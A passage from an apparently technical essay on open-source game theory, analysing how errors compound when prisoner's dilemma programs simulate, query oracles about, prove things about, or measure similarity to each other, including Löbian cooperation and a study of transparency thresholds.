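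If all three programs use one record, the false report is about player 2, and player 1 punishes her instead. With ε = 0.1 and a 1% rate of false defections, about 15% of games between cooperative programs end in punishment. In these games, the blamed player receives 5 instead of 6, the other receives 11, and player 1 receives nothing. On average, player 1's payoff falls from 6 to about 5.1, while the payoffs of players 2 and 3 rise to about 6.3.

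These false alarms slightly weaken the incentive to defect, because a real defector is almost certain to be the one player 1 punishes, while a player who keeps cooperating is as likely to gain from the next false report as to lose from it. The limit on ε therefore rises to about 0.19, but player 1 is worse off.

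## Methods that do not run a chain of simulations

All the programs discussed so far, including the ones that read a simulated history, learn about their opponents by running them. A program could also analyse its opponent, query an oracle, search for a proof or measure how similar the two programs are. Some of these methods avoid compounding errors, but others only make the errors harder to see.

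### Sampling the depth directly

The clever compiler that Oesterheld suggested would analyse both programs and draw the simulation depth directly instead of running the chain of simulations. Random memory faults and crashes therefore could not compound from one simulation to the next. If the analysis failed in 1% of runs, the program would defect about 1% of the time, whatever the value of ε.

These methods do not remove errors made by the programs themselves. Suppose Ben's program asks a language model to classify each simulated output, and the model sometimes misreads "cooperate". A correct analysis has to include those misreadings at every level where his program appears. It can replace the simulations with a single coin toss weighted by the self-play cooperation rate p, but this does not change p. If ε is 0.01 and false defections occur at a total rate of 1% per level, half from running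 the simulations and half from the programs, sampling the depth removes only the first half and raises cooperation from 50% to 67%.

The result looks better when the analysis ignores the misreadings. Suppose Ann's program recognises Ben's as a copying program, assumes that it copies perfectly, and cooperates. Ben's program still simulates hers, but hers starts no simulations, so only one report can be wrong. With ε and α both 0.01, Ben's program cooperates 99% of the time. Ann gets 1.97 and Ben gets 2.01.

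But Ann's program no longer responds to Ben's mistakes. If his false defection rate were 30%, he would get 2.30 and she would get 1.11, so he would gain by making his simulator worse.

Filan mentioned a more cautious shortcut. A program first checks whether its opponent's text is identical to its own, and grounds or simulates only if the texts differ. Two exact copies therefore run no simulations. If one copy has an extra space, the programs run the ordinary chain of simulations, which is much better than mutual defection.

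### Inspecting and testing the opponent

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries to remove the nested simulations by editing the opponent's code. The inspecting program finds every call in which the opponent simulates it, replaces that call with "cooperate", and checks whether the edited code can still defect. A grounded copying program passes because both its branches now return "cooperate".

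The edit also deletes every simulation that could go wrong, so the inspector can't detect errors. BudgetBot passes the inspection too, but in the real game it defects if its simulation runs out of time. Even without errors, two inspectors defect against each other, because neither contains a call that the other could replace.

Another way to stop the regress is to test the opponent against a fixed program. A program that Duclaux and colleagues call TitForTatBot runs its opponent against an unconditional cooperator and copies the opponent's move. When Ann and Ben both use it, Ann's program simulates Ben's, which simulates the unconditional cooperator, and the chain always ends there. With symmetric errors of 1%, each program cooperates with probability 0.980.

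The short chain limits the errors, but an opponent can pass the test by cooperating with unconditional cooperators and still defect against TitForTatBot. One program in the study by Duclaux and colleagues does this, earning 3 while TitForTatBot loses 1.

### Asking an oracle

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program couldn't answer itself. Fallenstein and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe one that answers questions about programs that can query the same oracle. It answers some questions at random, which avoids a contradiction when a program queries the oracle about its own next move and then does the opposite. If the oracle answers with a fair coin toss, the program's move is also a fair coin toss, so the answer is consistent with the behaviour. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses a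 shared reflective oracle to let players reason about each other's strategies without an infinite regress.

A copying program can use such an oracle in place of a simulation. With probability ε it cooperates without consulting the oracle, and otherwise it cooperates with the probability the oracle gives that its opponent will cooperate. Without errors, two such programs always cooperate, as do two copying programs that simulate each other.

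Suppose the oracle answers with a single move, which is wrong at rates α and β. The programs' cooperation rate then satisfies the same equation as for noisy copying, so they lose exactly as much cooperation as they would with a chain of simulations, although neither simulates anything. The errors compound because each program's behaviour still depends on the other's when they use an oracle.

An oracle that answers with a probability can do better or much worse, depending on the kind of error:

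| Oracle's answer | Cooperation at ε = 0.1 | Cooperation at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A move, wrong 1% of the time | 0.924 | 0.668 |
| A probability, at random one percentage point too high or too low | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| A probability, always one percentage point too low | 0.910 | 0.010 |

In the second row, errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. They cause a loss only near full cooperation, where the oracle can't report more than 100%. In the last row, every program cooperates slightly less than its opponent unless it grounds, so the cooperation rate x satisfies

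x = ε + (1 − ε)(x − 0.01), which gives x = 1 − 0.01(1 − ε)/ε.

At ε = 0.01 this bias destroys nearly all cooperation.

A program can correct for the bias by cooperating slightly more often than the oracle predicts its opponent will. The forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses NicerBot, which sets its probability of cooperation to its opponent's predicted probability plus ε. If ε is larger than the oracle's largest error, two NicerBots always cooperate. With ε = 0.02, a defector gets a payoff of only 0.09 against NicerBot when the oracle overestimates the defector's probability of cooperation by one percentage point.

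The post objects that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. With an accurate oracle and ε = 0.02, an opponent can cooperate 98% of the time and still receive full cooperation, which gains it 0.02. If the oracle's estimates are always one percentage point too low, this gain is halved. Lowering ε to 0.01 then removes the gain entirely, but the programs' equation becomes x = x again, which doesn't determine how much they cooperate.

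The post proposes giving each player one sample of the other's behaviour. If a program copied a noisy sample, the first row of the table would apply again.

### One proof in place of a regress

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, the program never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

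Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, lets two such programs avoid the regress that seems to arise because a proof about Ben's program would have to cover its search for a proof about Ann's, and so on. The theorem says that if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P.

Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. The argument goes as follows:

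1. Suppose P is provable. Then there is a proof that Ann's program cooperates and a proof that Ben's does.
2. Each program finds the proof about the other and cooperates, so P is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 follow from the programs' code, so the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.

Both searches therefore succeed and both programs cooperate. Neither program has to follow the other's reasoning down through many levels.

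The outcome depends on which move the programs try to prove their opponent will make. Duclaux and colleagues include a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. The same argument with the moves exchanged shows that two copies of this program defect against each other.

A program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but it can check every proof up to some length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) adapts Löb's theorem to this case. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld pointed out that the two programs don't need the same length limit. Filan noted that, unlike a chain of simulations, the proof doesn't take more computation as ε shrinks.

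### Proofs about noisy programs

Oesterheld proved in his 2022 note that a proof-based program and a grounded copying program cooperate with each other if there are no errors. The proof-based program cooperates if it can prove that the copying program cooperates. If the proof-based program cooperates, so does the copying program, whether it grounds or copies. So if the copying program's cooperation is provable, the copying program cooperates. Löb's theorem then implies that its cooperation is provable, so both programs cooperate.

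False reports of defection break the second step. When the proof-based program cooperates, the noisy copying program cooperates with probability only 1 − (1 − ε)α. Because the copying program defects on some random tapes, a sound system can't prove that it cooperates, so the proof-based program defects. The copying program then cooperates only if it grounds or receives a false report of cooperation.

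This happens for any α above zero. At α = 0, both players get 2. With ε = 0.1 and an error rate of one in a billion, the proof-based program gets about 0.3 and the copying program loses about 0.1. False cooperations alone do no harm here, because the copying program never receives a defection to misreport.

A less strict program could require a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least τ. Suppose such a proof exists for the noisy copying program. The proof-based program then cooperates, so the copying program cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)α. If

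(1 − ε)α ≤ 1 − τ,

this is at least τ, as the proof claimed. The system can verify this reasoning, so Löb's theorem again provides the proof. Oesterheld's note shows how a program can prove simple statements about probabilities by counting random tapes. It uses a probability threshold only for PrudentBot's other requirement, that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector.

With ε = 0.1 and both error rates at 1%, the results are:

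| What the program must prove | Proof-based program cooperates | Copying program cooperates | Payoffs (proof-based, copying) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain cooperation, ignoring errors | 1 | 0.991 | 1.97, 2.01 |
| Certain cooperation, including errors | 0 | 0.109 | 0.33, −0.11 |
| At least 99% cooperation, including errors | 1 | 0.991 | 1.97, 2.01 |

In the first row, the proof describes the copying program as its author intended it. The outcome is good, but the proof would be the same if the real error rate were 30%, and the proof-based program would then get only 1.19. In the last row, the program would stop cooperating if it accounted for an error rate that high.

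Two threshold programs also avoid compounding. Suppose each program's search crashes 1% of the time, and a program defects when its search crashes. Both require 99% cooperation. Each can prove that the other cooperates unless the other's search crashes, so each cooperates 99% of the time and has an expected payoff of 1.98. If they required certainty, they would never cooperate.

The threshold lets an opponent exploit the program to some extent. With τ = 0.99, Ben can write a program that defects on 1% of tapes, which raises his payoff by 0.01 and lowers Ann's by 0.03. If he defects more often, her program stops cooperating altogether. A copying program instead responds to each extra defection in proportion.

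PrudentBot needs a threshold for both of its requirements. Suppose it demands at least 99% cooperation with itself and at least 90% defection against an unconditional defector. The second demand means that

(1 − ε)(1 − β) ≥ 0.9,

so with errors of 1%, the copying program's ε can be at most 0.091, compared with 0.1 without errors.

PrudentBot has a further difficulty if it can check only proofs up to a fixed length. To prove that another proof-based program defects against a defector, it must prove that the other program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can be longer than the limit on the search. Whether two length-limited PrudentBots cooperate depends on how long these proofs have to be, which is an open question.

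It may also be difficult or impossible to prove things about a program such as a large neural network, as Cooper and colleagues note. In the AXRP interview, Filan said he sees the proof-based work as a model of agents that have good beliefs about each other, whether or not those beliefs are exact proofs.

### Belief in place of proof

In the forum post *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, Abram Demski explains that Löb's theorem fails if "provable" is replaced by "believed with high probability". The threshold programs above avoid this problem because they have an exact proof of a statement about probability.

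Demski suggests using a simpler result called Payor's lemma. Applied to cooperation, it concerns agents that reason roughly, "I will cooperate if I am confident enough that the group would cooperate if it were believed to." Demski derives a version of the lemma for probabilistic beliefs, but leaves open whether that version's assumptions are consistent once they cover beliefs about beliefs.

Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to settle this with an existing logic known to be consistent. The proof assumes that a statement has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. Demski replied that this assumption is false in that logic, because a sentence that says its own probability is below 1 must get probability 1, although it is neither true nor provable. Kumar later called the post's framing somewhat confused but stood by some of its core intuitions.

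A commenter on that post considered three agents that might not cooperate even when their conditions hold. If each is at least 99% likely to cooperate, all three cooperate with probability at least 97%. In this calculation, the errors add up across the agents and don't compound over levels of reasoning. But Demski noted that the argument shows only that the agents should be expected to cooperate if their probability estimates are any good. In May 2026 the wiki entry *Payor's Lemma* still described the probabilistic version as something that might work out.

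### Measuring similarity

Duclaux and colleagues compare their model of partial information with an earlier one from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). In the earlier model, each program receives a single number that measures how different the two programs are. An example with uniform noise shows how this can support cooperation.

Each program has a threshold t and receives a reading, which is the difference between the two programs' thresholds plus an error. The error is equally likely to take any value between 0 and z, and the two programs' errors are independent. A program cooperates if its reading is at most t. If both programs use t = z, their thresholds don't differ, so no reading exceeds z and both always cooperate.

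Suppose Ann lowers her threshold by a small amount h. Both readings rise by h. Ben's program now defects when its error is above z − h, which has probability h/z. Ann's program defects when its error is above z − 2h, because its reading has risen and its threshold has fallen. She therefore saves 2ch/z and loses bh/z, so she doesn't gain if

b ≥ 2c.

Raising her threshold doesn't help her either. Her program keeps cooperating, while Ben's starts to defect.

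The condition doesn't depend on the size of the noise. If the errors become ten times larger, the players can choose thresholds ten times larger and still cooperate fully. Errors don't compound because each program takes one reading, independently of the other's. If 1% of readings were so high that the program always defected, each player would get 1.98.

Similarity requires a higher benefit than copying does. Copying can deter defection whenever b is above c, if errors are rare enough. The example also lets players choose only a threshold. If Ben could submit a program that looked the same as Ann's but always defected, measuring similarity would not protect her.

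### A jump from defection to cooperation

Duclaux and colleagues tested partial information in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the running example. Players choose among eight programs, of which two are unconditional, four test their opponents by simulation, and two search for proofs. As before, each program receives only a belief about its opponent, and cooperates if the total probability of the candidates it would cooperate with is high enough. The researchers call the required probability the program's caution.

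They measure transparency as the average share of the program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that this information removes. At 0 the program learns nothing, and at 1 it knows exactly which program it faces. In the main version, programs that behave alike are harder to tell apart.

With caution at 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appears at 0.48. In simulations where more successful programs became more common, no population reached full cooperation at 0.47. All of them did at 0.48, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium.

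More cautious programs need more information:

| Caution | Transparency needed, similar behaviour | Transparency needed, similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row resembles the failure of the proof-based program that requires certainty. Any remaining doubt about the opponent rules out full cooperation.

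The jump is possible because the programs act on a threshold. With caution at 0.8, a program defects if the candidates it would cooperate with have a total probability of 79%, and cooperates if they have 81%. A copying program has no threshold, so a small increase in the error rate lowers its cooperation only slightly. Copying programs also reach a limit when symmetric errors exceed one third, but before that, the most cooperation they can sustain in the running example falls gradually from 100% to 50%.

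In this model, a program always receives the same information about a given opponent. When transparency is low, that information can be vague, but it never varies by chance, so low transparency is different from a high error rate. It is closer to an imperfect model of the opponent than to a random misreading.

The figure of 0.48 also depends on the choice of programs. Players can't switch to anything outside the eight, and the measure of how similarly two programs behave counts how many of the eight they treat differently. Duclaux and colleagues repeated their analysis with seven, ten and twelve programs, but only for full transparency. The single threshold also depends on assuming one answer to an open question about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, at higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency, then disappear and return as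 transparency increases.

All eight programs are deterministic, so the grounded copying program is not among them. Programs that cooperate with intermediate probabilities could move the jump or make it more gradual.
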